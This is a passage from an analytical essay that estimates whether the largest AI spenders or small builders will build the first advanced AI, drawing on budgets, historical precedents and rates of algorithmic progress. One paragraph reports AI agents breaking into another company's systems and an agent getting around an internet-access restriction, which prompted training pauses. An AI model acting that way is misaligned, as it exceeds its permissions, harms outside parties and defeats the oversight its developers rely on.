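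Goetz's broader expectation has held up best, since every developer now near the front spends billions of dollars a year. But the two leaders weren't large corporations when he wrote, and a forecast based on the biggest technology budgets of 2013 would have missed both. Investors moved money to promising newcomers faster than the incumbents turned their wealth into better models. The budgets that matter to a forecast are therefore the ones developers will have when one of them succeeds.

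### Who the builder is when the computers are rented

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. The same processor can therefore appear as capital spending in Amazon's accounts and as a compute expense in Anthropic's, so adding the two would count it twice.

A laboratory's computing is also harder to separate from a cloud company's when the cloud company sells access to the laboratory's model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic counts all the revenue from such sales as its own and pays for the compute. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20 percent of the revenue and didn't pay for the compute. Epoch AI thinks the processors Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models might add about 25 percent to OpenAI's total. OpenAI couldn't necessarily switch those processors to research, which is a good reason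 to leave them out of its budget for building the first advanced AI.

For Goetz's purpose, the builder should be whoever decides what to train and controls the finished model. By that standard Anthropic is the builder of Claude, even if Google designed many of the chips and owns the data center. A looser standard would give Google a share in the success of Anthropic, a rival that has committed about $121 billion to Google, and would make the 2013 bet look better.

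Cloud providers still have some power over the developers who rent from them. Anthropic complained in its draft prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see it as a competitor and won't provide all the capacity it needs. Besides its contracts with them, it has committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX and about $161 billion to equipment leases through the chip company Broadcom. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it is also developing its own dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct. A small builder who rents eight processors has less risk of being refused capacity, because no provider regards the order as a threat.

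### What a fall in investment would change

The largest budgets depend on investors, who could withdraw their support. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft covered its spending from its operations. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the companies building AI data centres to announce a spending cut within six months.

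Some spenders are more exposed to a funding shortage than others. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, and Dina reports that it was still trying to close a reduced funding round of $20 billion in December. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million and then raised more than $100 billion by selling shares. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

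But Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, of which about $70 billion is due within a year. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, about one and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic would still owe the money even if its customers stopped increasing their spending.

In a downturn, companies with profitable older businesses could keep going while independent laboratories cut back or sold themselves. Microsoft had $18.6 billion of cash left after its capital spending in the third quarter, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*. Alphabet was $9.1 billion short, but it has a search business to fall back on. A downturn might therefore make Goetz's original bet more likely to prove right.

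Lower rental prices for AI processors might also help small builders. Rents rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, but by December The Information was reporting unsold servers and falling rents. A hobbyist who rents by the hour benefits from lower prices immediately, while a laboratory with a ten-year contract may have to keep paying the old rate.

Neither effect would change the overall shape of the distribution much. If the five largest spenders halved their budgets and 100,000 small builders kept theirs, the tail exponent would rise only from 0.77 to 0.81. OpenAI would still spend more than a million times as much as the individual with $3,000.

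## What it cost to be first with earlier technologies

Today's budgets show who could pay for a very expensive AI, but not that the first one has to be expensive. Goetz's only evidence that it does was his two precedents, the Moon landing and the human genome. He conceded in *I know when the Singularity will occur* that a very clever person could have invented cheap sequencing in the 1990s and sequenced the genome single-handedly, though nobody did.

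### The Moon and the atomic bomb

The United States spent $25.8 billion on Project Apollo between 1960 and 1973. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* converts this to about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a report for Congress, gives $19.4 billion, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars, which is roughly $147 billion today. The Planetary Society's figure is higher because it includes a third more spending and adjusts for inflation using an index of aerospace costs, which have risen faster than prices in general.

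The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $33 billion today. The original estimate was $148 million, about a fifteenth of the final cost. Nobody knew which way of producing bomb fuel would work best, so the Army built plants for both enriched uranium and plutonium, a precaution that small builders can rarely afford.

Each project took about 0.4 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year, according to Stine. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a 2020 paper on whether a state could sprint to AGI, Levin and Maas calculated that the same share was then about $80 billion a year. With American GDP now around $31 trillion, it is about $125 billion. Levin and Maas thought a sprint on that scale would be beyond the private sector, but OpenAI's expected outlays for 2026 are already roughly two-thirds of that $125 billion.

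The ideas behind the bomb cost far less to develop than the bomb itself. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for nuclear fission in 1938 with equipment that fitted on a laboratory bench. Levin and Maas argue that spending even 40 percent of GDP on military nuclear physics from 1932 would probably not have produced a bomb by 1935. Nobody could yet divide the problem into parts such as enrichment, metallurgy and explosive lenses, so there was no sensible way to spend the money.

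They use "surface area" to mean how easily people can split a problem and work on the pieces at the same time. In the contest model, beta would rise as the surface area grows. Spending more would improve a builder's chances only slightly while the field still lacks a basic idea, but much more once the remaining work is engineering.

### The genome and its cheaper rival

The often-quoted $3 billion cost of the human genome covers far more than reading one genome. NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, puts American funding for the Human Genome Project at about $2.7 billion. That money also paid for new technology, studies of other organisms and work on ethics. The yearly figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* add up to about $3.7 billion for 1990 to 2003. Inflation probably explains most of the difference, and either total is roughly $7 billion in today's dollars.

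The National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that the first finished human genome sequence alone cost between $500 million and $1 billion, or very roughly $1 billion to $2 billion in today's dollars. Researchers spent about $300 million of this on a rough draft, which they produced in 15 months.

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a private competitor, soon named Celera Genomics. He planned to sequence most of the genome in three years for $300 million, according to Human Genome News' *Private-Sector Sequencing Planned* (1998). That was about a tenth of the public project's headline cost, but the headline cost included a decade of preparation. The public draft alone cost almost exactly as much as Venter's plan.

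Celera used a "shotgun" method, which breaks the whole genome into random fragments, reads them, and uses a computer to put them in order. The company ran 300 sequencing machines for nine months, according to *The Celera paper* (Weitzman, 2001). It also used the public project's data, which the public researchers released as they went along.

Estimates of how much Celera borrowed from the public project differ. The Sanger Institute's *Comparison of draft human sequence versions from the public and private domain* says that Celera's own fragments covered the genome 5.1 times over and the public data 7.5 times, so Celera produced about 40 percent of what it used. Celera counted the public data as covering the genome only 2.9 times, which would raise its own contribution to 64 percent. The Sanger Institute, a partner in the public project, had a reason to prefer the first count. It argued that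 Celera had cut the public sequence into neat, gapless pieces that were more useful than the same number of random ones.

Celera also benefited from research that neither count includes. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Private Sector and HGP* notes that government money supported the core optical design of Celera's sequencing machines. Reading one DNA base cost about $10 when the public project began and 10 to 20 cents by 2001. At the old price, reading the genome's 3 billion bases once would have cost $30 billion.

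Both of Goetz's precedents took large investments. But the race to sequence the human genome also shows that a late entrant can catch up for a fraction of the total cost when the leader publishes its work. Celera was still a large builder, since $300 million in 1998 is about $600 million now.

### The Wright brothers and Bitcoin

The best-known counterexample is the aeroplane. Wilbur and Orville Wright spent less than $1,000 (about $36,000 today) developing theirs, using profits from their bicycle business. Samuel Langley, who led the Smithsonian Institution, spent about 70 times as much and failed. *Winning Without Subsidies* (Grinder and Cooper, 2017) reports these figures, citing the historian David McCullough.

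Langley had studied aerodynamics for 17 years, flown large powered models, and received $50,000 from the War Department, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In December 1903 his aircraft broke up at launch and fell into the Potomac. The Wrights flew nine days later. They had used gliders and a home-made wind tunnel to work out how to control an aircraft, so most of their mistakes cost little, while Langley risked his full-size machine on every attempt.

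If chances were proportional to budgets (a beta of 1), the Wrights would have had one chance in 71 of beating Langley. Their win alone can't establish that beta was lower than 1, because upsets occasionally happen at any ordinary value. Langley's budget was also only about $2.5 million in today's money, which a small AI builder might have. A frugal small project therefore beat a better-funded small project, and no competitor had resources close to those of a modern AI laboratory.

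Bitcoin, the first digital currency to work at scale without a central operator, probably cost little more. Its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, said in 2008 that the coding had taken about a year and a half, and launched the network on ordinary computers in January 2009. Eighteen months of one programmer's time at $150,000 a year would cost $225,000. Nakamoto used other people's published work on cryptography, including a scheme for making computers prove that they had done a calculation. DigiCash, an earlier digital-money company backed by professional investors, had gone bankrupt in 1998.

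The Bitcoin network now uses vast amounts of electricity and specialised hardware, but those costs came after it had succeeded, so Nakamoto could be first without paying them.

### AI's own firsts

The table gives the direct cost of six well-known advances in AI, at the prices of the time. The figures for Deep Blue and the transformer are rough calculations, explained below.

| System | Year | Direct cost | Main costs left out |
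|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 1997 | At least several million dollars | Earlier university work |
| AlexNet | 2012 | $1,000 for two graphics cards | Labelled images, salaries |
| Transformer | 2017 | About $1,000 of computing | Earlier experiments, salaries |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4.6 million to $12 million | Earlier models, salaries |
| OpenAI o1 | 2024 | Undisclosed | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | About $6 million | Earlier research, salaries |

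Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match, grew out of a student project at Carnegie Mellon University. The students had shown that their approach worked by 1988, when their machine Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament game. IBM then hired members of the team and paid to develop the approach into Deep Blue. Six people at $150,000 a year for eight years would have cost about $7 million, not counting the 480 custom chess chips and the supercomputer that held them.

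AlexNet is the clearest case of a small group doing both. Three researchers at the University of Toronto trained it in under a week on two gaming graphics cards, and it won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition competition by a wide margin. They didn't have to pay for the more than one million labelled images they used, which another university team had assembled with the help of tens of thousands of online workers. The Toronto group did not stay independent for long. In 2013, a commenter under Goetz's post noted that Google had already hired one of the three, Geoffrey Hinton.

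The transformer also cost little to demonstrate. Google researchers trained the larger version in their 2017 paper in three and a half days on eight processors. That is 672 processor-hours, or about $1,000 at $1.50 per processor-hour. A university group could have afforded that run, though the researchers worked for one of the richest companies in the world. OpenAI then spent millions of dollars on GPT-3 to show how much the same design could do at a much larger scale. Levin and Maas cite an estimate of $12 million for its training, and remark that this was less than the cost of the missiles and pilot's helmet for one F-35 fighter.

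The step to reasoning models may again have been cheap for anyone who already had a strong model. OpenAI hasn't published what it spent on o1, the first widely used reasoning model. DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months after o1's preview, and later reported that training its existing base model to reason had cost $294,000. The base model's final training run had cost about $5.6 million, which DeepSeek said excluded earlier research and experiments. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs made up between 10 and 23 percent of research compute. If the same was true at DeepSeek, its total spending on research compute would have been about $26 million to $61 million.

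DeepSeek also had o1 to follow, so these figures are better evidence of the cost of coming second than of coming first.

In these cases, a small builder could still afford to demonstrate a new idea, but the cost of building a system that astonished people rose from about $1,000 for AlexNet to millions of dollars for GPT-3 eight years later. Goetz's milestone is a working system, so the cost of building the system matters more, unless a small builder can borrow most of the expensive parts, as the Toronto group borrowed its images.

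### A count of important innovations

Any argument from individual cases depends on who picks them. A research fellow tried to be more systematic in an exploratory study of how often the US government controls important innovations, which bears on the prediction that a government will take over AGI. The study used Bill Anderson-Samways's list of the equivalent of 27.5 innovations between 1886 and 2023. He looked for technologies with many uses across the economy, ambitious goals that a scientific field had openly pursued, and technologies with both civilian and military uses.

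The fellow defined control as the power to make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. By that definition, the government controlled 7.7 of the 27.5 innovations, or 28 percent. The counts include fractions because some cases had several developers.

To compare cheap and expensive innovations, the fellow expressed the final developer's spending as a share of GDP at the time and applied that share to today's economy. The government controlled three of the eight innovations that cost more than $1 billion on this measure (38 percent) and 4.7 of the 19.5 cheaper ones (24 percent). Since AI development is expensive, the fellow counted each expensive case three times, which gave an illustrative 31 percent for government control of AGI. A separate calculation, which assumed ten years of cold war between the United States and China, gave 30 percent.

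These differences are based on few cases. The gap between 38 and 24 percent has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. The fellow presents the numbers as input for further research.

A critic objected to how the list codes government control. It records none for the aeroplane, although manufacturers such as Boeing and Lockheed were working for the government during the Second World War. It also records none for the decoding of the human genome, which the government initiated, directed and largely paid for. If the genome is one of the eight expensive cases, correcting that entry alone would raise the figure from 38 to 50 percent. The critic also found the entries uneven in breadth, since they include both "nanotechnology" and a single method for changing which hosts a virus can infect.

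The fellow replied that the label for the aeroplane refers to the Wrights, who had no government affiliation when they flew. The critic answered that, by the same logic, nobody could ever call AI government-controlled, because academics invented neural networks decades ago. They disagreed about whether the first demonstration or the large-scale system counts as the invention, and the fellow admitted that the list doesn't treat this consistently. Nobody knows which stage will be decisive for AGI.

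The study's division by cost is more useful for Goetz's question than its division by control. Only eight of the 27.5 innovations, or 29 percent, cost their final developer more than $1 billion, even after an adjustment that raises the Wrights' $1,000 to more than $1 million. That counts against the idea that very large investments dominate important firsts in general. It doesn't show that hobbyists dominate them, because the cheaper innovations cost as much as $675 million or so, the adjusted figure for the network that became the internet.

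### How lists of firsts mislead

Cost affects which projects people remember. A project that uses a noticeable share of the national economy becomes famous for its size, and the Wright brothers are famous partly because they were bicycle makers with little money who beat a government-funded scientist. An invention that cost a medium-sized company $20 million is less likely to be remembered. Goetz compared only goals as ambitious as human-level AI, but people judge ambition partly by expense. If someone had sequenced the human genome on a small budget, he might not have considered it a comparable achievement.

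Levin and Maas have the same problem. They argue that AGI will probably need large-scale engineering because the most comparable precedents did, citing the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project, the Large Hadron Collider and a gravitational-wave observatory. These are all large engineering projects, so they could hardly have supported any other conclusion.

Failures are missing too, and small ones are much harder to find than large ones. Stine reports that the federal government spent $118 billion, in 2008 dollars, on energy research after the oil shocks, an effort most observers consider less successful than Apollo. But few people recorded what amateurs spent on aircraft that failed to fly.

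The missing failures matter when a forecaster uses past firsts to estimate each builder's chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that small builders achieved ten of 20 famous firsts, and large builders achieved the other ten in 20 attempts. If 10,000 small builders had tried, their success rate would have been one in a thousand. At those rates, the odds would favor a million small AI builders over five large ones by 400 to one. If ten million small builders had tried in the past, the odds would instead favor the five large AI builders by 2.5 to one. The list of winners is the same in both cases, and nobody knows the number of attempts to within a factor of a thousand.

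### Whether the first AI has a minimum cost

Some goals are expensive no matter how much people know. A Moon landing requires a rocket that can carry people and their supplies out of Earth's gravity and bring them back. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing. NASA's current programme, Artemis, will have cost roughly $105 billion by its first landing, planned for 2028. The price has fallen by less than two-thirds after more than half a century of better computers, materials and commercial rockets.

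Mathematical proofs and computer programs like Bitcoin have no such minimum. The right person might finish either one at a desk. Even if past attempts at such a goal were expensive, a cheap one could still succeed.

The minimum cost of sequencing a genome turned out to be very low, but nobody could reach it at first. According to NHGRI, the draft that cost about $300 million in 2000 would have cost less than $1,500 by late 2015, a roughly 200,000-fold drop. The later method is easier partly because it compares each new genome with the one the public project produced. Goetz was right that a cheap method was possible, but it arrived after the expensive one had succeeded.

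AI resembles sequencing the genome more than reaching the Moon, because its costs fit the pattern of a technology that is expensive for whoever does it first and cheap soon afterwards. No known physical law makes a thinking machine expensive, and the human brain learns on a tiny fraction of a data centre's power. The price of matching a given AI system falls quickly, as it did for GPT-3, but the systems closest to Goetz's milestone have come from the largest spenders.

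AI resembles the Human Genome Project only up to a point, because biologists in 1990 already had a working method of sequencing and a definite finish line. Levin and Maas inferred in 2020 that AI had no comparable plan, partly because no laboratory had raised even a few billion dollars a year. Investors have since provided far more, so they evidently believe a plan exists. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, believed something similar in 1983 and spent about $100 million a year for a decade on what people would now call AGI. Today's investors have much better evidence, since they can try the systems they are paying to improve. But if a basic idea is still missing, AI is closer to nuclear physics in 1932 than to genome sequencing in 1990, and having the largest budget is much less of an advantage.

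## How far a small builder lags behind the largest spenders

The price of matching a given AI system falls every year, so a small builder can eventually afford what only a corporation can afford today. How long that takes depends on how much less the small builder spends and how quickly the price falls.

### Turning the budget gap into years

Suppose a leader has just spent its whole budget on a new system, and that this budget is *R* times a small builder's. If the cost of repeating the result falls by a factor *f* each year, it will have fallen by *f* to the power of *t* after *t* years. The small builder can afford the system once that number reaches *R*, so

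lag = ln *R* / ln *f*.

If an individual has $10,000 and a corporation spends $1 billion on a training run, the ratio of their budgets, *R*, is 100,000. The individual lags by about 10.5 years if the cost falls threefold a year, 6.4 years if it falls sixfold, and 2.8 years if it falls sixtyfold.

The budgets don't need to be exact, because the formula uses their logarithm. An individual with ten times as much money would still wait 8.4 years at the threefold rate. The lag depends more on the rate, which nobody knows well.

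### How fast the cost falls

Most of the fall comes from algorithmic progress, a loose term for better methods and better training data, which let developers reach the same performance with less compute. The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many different tests on one scale.

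The sixtyfold rate is the highest of several estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given test score with less training compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the trends gives 60, but the median is 16. The author expects about 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

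Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates, whose error bars together range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some estimates depend on only a few models, because developers often don't disclose their training compute and models reach top scores on most tests too soon to show a long trend. The essay's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At the best guess, the individual with $10,000 lags by five years, and the interval implies a range of 3 to 17 years.

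Controlled experiments give a much lower rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public designs and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency improved only 1.57-fold a year, which would put the individual 25 years behind. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about $20 of rented H100 time, and they warn that many improvements help mainly at larger scales. They also left out synthetic data, which is training text written by other models.

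If improvements help large runs more than small ones, no single value of *f* applies to everybody. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023 for a run of about 10²² operations, but perhaps only 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶. An individual with $10,000 is closer to the first case, since that sum now rents about 5 × 10²¹ operations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to exploit them. Algorithmic progress then wouldn't bring the leader's results within a small builder's reach. The same paper suggests that developers with a fixed amount of compute might look for methods that suit small runs, as university groups already do.

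Better hardware shortens the lag a little. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years in the number format most relevant to AI, while their launch prices double about every five years. Performance per dollar therefore improves about 1.4-fold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a similar figure of 1.3. Multiplying the 1.4-fold gain from hardware by the threefold gain from algorithms gives a combined improvement of 4.2-fold a year.

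| Yearly gain from algorithms | Lag from algorithms alone | Lag with cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never catches up | 34 years |
| 3-fold | 10.5 years | 8.0 years |
| 6-fold | 6.4 years | 5.4 years |
| 10-fold | 5.0 years | 4.4 years |
| 60-fold | 2.8 years | 2.6 years |

### What it would take to be first

When everyone shares the same method, the small builder is never first, however large *f* is, because falling costs help the leader too. If the cost of the largest runs keeps multiplying by 2.4 each year while the individual's budget stays at $10,000, the lag at a combined rate of 4.2 grows by about seven months every year.

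To be first, the small builder needs a method at least *R* times as efficient as the leader's, and the leader must not have it. For the individual, *R* is 100,000. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the whole field's progress from 2012 to 2023 comes to about 22,000-fold, so the individual's secret method would have to improve efficiency more than everybody's published work did in those eleven years. Byrnes thinks brain-like AI could be such a method. No recorded advantage among language model developers comes close to that size. Mertens and colleagues found that the most efficient developer in their sample got about 61 times as much from its compute as small developers did, mostly with small models.

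A smaller secret that gave the individual a 61-fold advantage would cut the lag at the threefold rate from 10.5 years to 6.7, which is still far too long to win a race.

The highest estimates of *f* are the least relevant to being first, because they partly measure how easy it is to follow another developer. With small developers included, the data that Mertens and colleagues collected show about an 8,000-fold fall in the compute needed to reach a modest test score. If that took the 27 months from January 2023 to March 2025, the rate was about 54-fold a year. But small models are often trained on the output of large ones, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's review mentions an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute.

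### The lag of open-weight models

Epoch AI put the lag between the best open-weight models and the best models overall at about four months in 2026. That figure describes companies with large budgets, such as Z.ai, that publish their finished models. The fact that a hobbyist can download one of these models doesn't show that a hobbyist could have made it.

A lag of four months is surprisingly short, even for these companies. OpenAI's budget was about 42 times Z.ai's, so the formula predicts a lag of 2.6 years at a combined rate of 4.2, and ten months at the highest rate in the table. The most likely explanation is that the followers copy the leaders, which the formula doesn't account for.

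Epoch AI's essay on compute gaps describes how followers use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output, to help them catch up. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) this way. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models took only about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. It would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in ordinary use, in which case the true lag is longer than four months.

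A hobbyist can use distillation too, but saving several-fold makes little difference to someone who is behind by a factor of 100,000.

### Training, running and building on a model

Most of what individuals do with AI costs far less than training it. Running an existing model costs the least, and its price drops quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the cost of reaching a given test score with the best models has fallen five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, somebody who can afford a hundredth of today's price would wait two to three years for the same result. The falling price matters a great deal for misuse, since a person can do harm with a model that somebody else trained, but it can't make that person the first builder.

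Building on an existing model is more promising for a small builder. Suppose the best available model falls just short of an average human, and only because it needs a better way to remember its earlier work. A programmer might add that for a few thousand dollars. The 100,000-fold gap in training budgets wouldn't matter, because the programmer would rent the trained model or download it for free.

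The programmer's disadvantage is then limited access to the model. Its developer can work with it before release and use thousands of copies to look for the same missing part. The programmer would have to find something the developer missed in the months before release. Many outsiders would be looking, which improves the chance that one of them finds it, and the same software might work on several companies' models. But if the developer keeps its best model to itself, outsiders have to start from a weaker one. Whether the programmer counts as the first builder also depends on whose spending is included.

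### Whether the leaders' advantage shrinks

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' extra compute will buy them less and less. By "meek" models they mean those with a small budget. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run with one that starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, and both developers benefit equally. Each model's error follows a scaling law,

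*L* = 1070 *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where *C* is effective compute, the number of operations multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The meek developer's effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold. After *t* years the difference between their errors is

Δ*L* = 1070 [(3.92^*t* *C*₀)^(−0.155) − (14^*t* *C*₀)^(−0.155)],

where *C*₀, the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, is about 10²⁰ operations.

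The difference starts at zero, peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years, and shrinks to 0.09 by year ten, even though the leader is then spending about $340 million on each run. It shrinks because neither developer can get below an error of 1.7, and extra spending reduces the leader's error less as it nears that floor.

The assumptions can't hold for long. After 20 years the difference would be only 0.01, but the leader would be spending more than $100 trillion on a run, roughly what the world produces in a year. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson tested what happens if investment stops growing after five years and found that the gap changes little.

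Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use, the best has been catching up with the best model at any price. Among models of a fixed size, which they use as a rough proxy for a fixed training budget, the gap seems to be constant or growing.

In the model, a small builder falls further behind in time even as its gap in error with the leader shrinks. The part of the error above the floor starts at 0.85. The leader cuts it to 0.1 after 5.2 years and to 0.01 after 10.9 years, and the meek developer reaches those levels 4.9 and 10.1 years later. Between the leader's two dates, the gap in error falls from 0.18 to 0.08 while the lag doubles. So even if the paper is right that meek models end up nearly as good as the best, a small builder would still have no chance of being first.

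### When a small lead is enough

Whether a small gap in error matters depends on what people want from the system. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up partly by the same researchers, prove that the gap always closes eventually on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On measures without a limit, it usually persists. (The exceptions are measures that grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.)

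The same ability can fall on either side of this line, depending on whether we measure single steps or whole tasks. Suppose a system must get every step of a task right, and it fails at each step with a small probability ε. The longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps, which is about 69 steps if it fails at 1 percent of them and 693 if it fails at 0.1 percent. Those two systems score almost the same on single steps, 99 and 99.9 percent, but the second can complete tasks ten times as long.

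Lagging behind the largest spenders can matter little once a system is good enough. More compute still makes chess programs stronger, but one running on a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some dangerous abilities may be similar. If most of the harm becomes possible once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a weapon, further improvement adds little danger, and in time many small builders could train a model that can do this.

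In a race to be first, all that counts is who passes the threshold earliest. Fogelson and colleagues exclude winner-takes-all contests from their framework, noting that the leader always keeps some advantage, however tiny, even on measures where the gap closes. Luck could overturn a tiny advantage, but flattening makes this easier for the small builder only if luck does something other than make compute use more efficient, such as leading a project to choose a better training goal. If luck works through efficiency, the flattening curve shrinks its effect as much as the effect of money, and the small builder still needs luck to make it 100,000 times more efficient than the largest spender. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure that their model applies when an AI learns from its own experience or synthetic data instead of a fixed body of human text.

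### Know-how, leaks and theft

Some people think the know-how for AGI is already widespread. AI techniques tend to be simple once somebody has found them, and experts could see the rough direction of several recent advances, including reasoning models and agents, years ahead. The missing parts may be similar. For example, researchers can already list plausible ingredients for an AI that can work on long projects, including summaries of earlier work, searchable notes and longer training exercises. On this view, most capable engineers lack only the compute and the desire to build AGI.

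This is a good argument that many others would soon follow the first builder. But it also suggests that the first builder would be one of the largest spenders, because if everybody knows roughly what to do, those with the most money can do it soonest. Builders who know the plausible ingredients would also still need compute for experiments to find the right combination.

Published methods shorten the lag mainly for organisations that can already afford to use them. Epoch AI's essay reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. But even a company that understood a new method the day it appeared might need three months for the training run, while the leader kept advancing. If the leaders publish less, *f* falls for everybody else. A drop in the combined rate from 4.2 to 2 would lengthen the individual's lag from 8 years to almost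 17.

Someone who steals a model's parameters and has the hardware to run it catches up immediately. Stealing a finished model can't put the thief first, because the owner already has it. Someone who stole a nearly finished model might complete it before its owner did, but the last stage of training would probably still need a large cluster, so a rival company or a state is the most likely to win by theft.

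### Pauses at the leading laboratories

A leader can also lose time by choice. After its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped other training of its most capable models after an agent got around a restriction on its internet access. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

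Two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month lead, but a pause of a few months could let a well-funded follower catch up if it kept working and had enough compute to go beyond what it could copy. Anthropic and OpenAI are less than four months apart, so a pause at only one of them could easily change which is first.

A hobbyist with $10,000 gains almost nothing, because at a combined rate of 4.2 times a year, every leader would have to stop for eight years before that sum bought what they have today. Algorithms would also have to keep improving at the same speed without the leaders' research.

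Unlike stopping training, holding back a release may make a company's followers and outside programmers lag further behind, because followers can't distil the model and programmers can't build on it. The company can still be first, since the unreleased model already exists.

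## How the weighting changes forecasts

The prediction that a small builder would lag far behind is based on everyone using the same methods. A forecaster who can't rule out a cheap secret method has to estimate how likely each possibility is.

### A worked example

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the first AI has a minimum cost that only the largest spenders can meet. Otherwise it depends on an insight that every researcher is equally likely to have, and the largest spenders employ a fifth of the researchers. The chance that one of the largest spenders is first is then

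0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84,

which leaves 0.16 for everyone else. This is cruder than the calculation with alpha and beta, but a forecaster can do it without knowing either exponent.

The figures of 80 percent and one fifth are only illustrations. If *w* is the credence in a minimum cost and *s* is the largest spenders' share of researchers, everyone else's chance of building the first advanced AI is (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*).

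| Credence in a minimum cost | Largest spenders employ 5% of researchers | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 40% | 25% |
| 80% | 19% | 16% | 10% |
| 95% | 5% | 4% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Everyone else's chance changes by about a factor of two across a row and by a factor of 50 down a column. The formula doesn't include budgets, so once the largest spenders can meet the minimum cost, it makes no difference whether they outspend a hobbyist by a factor of a thousand or a million. Doubt about whether there is a minimum cost therefore puts a lower limit on the chance that a small builder succeeds, unless the largest spenders employ nearly all the researchers.

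The number of hackers also makes little difference. Doubling the number of outside researchers would cut the largest spenders' share from a fifth to a ninth, but it would raise everyone else's chance only from 16 to about 18 percent. No number of newcomers could raise that chance above 20 percent. Goetz's "no matter how many" is nearly right here because of the 80 percent credence in a minimum cost, not because of a power law.

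"Everyone else" also includes universities and medium-sized companies. If only a quarter of the outside researchers work alone or in small groups, small builders have a 4 percent chance.

New evidence should change the credence that the first AI depends on an insight. For example, a small team might match a frontier model across many kinds of work with a thousandth of the compute. If that result is three times as likely when the first AI depends on an insight as when it doesn't, seeing it would raise the credence in an insight from 20 to 43 percent, and everyone else's chance of building the first AI from 16 to 34 percent.

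### Published forecasts of who will be first

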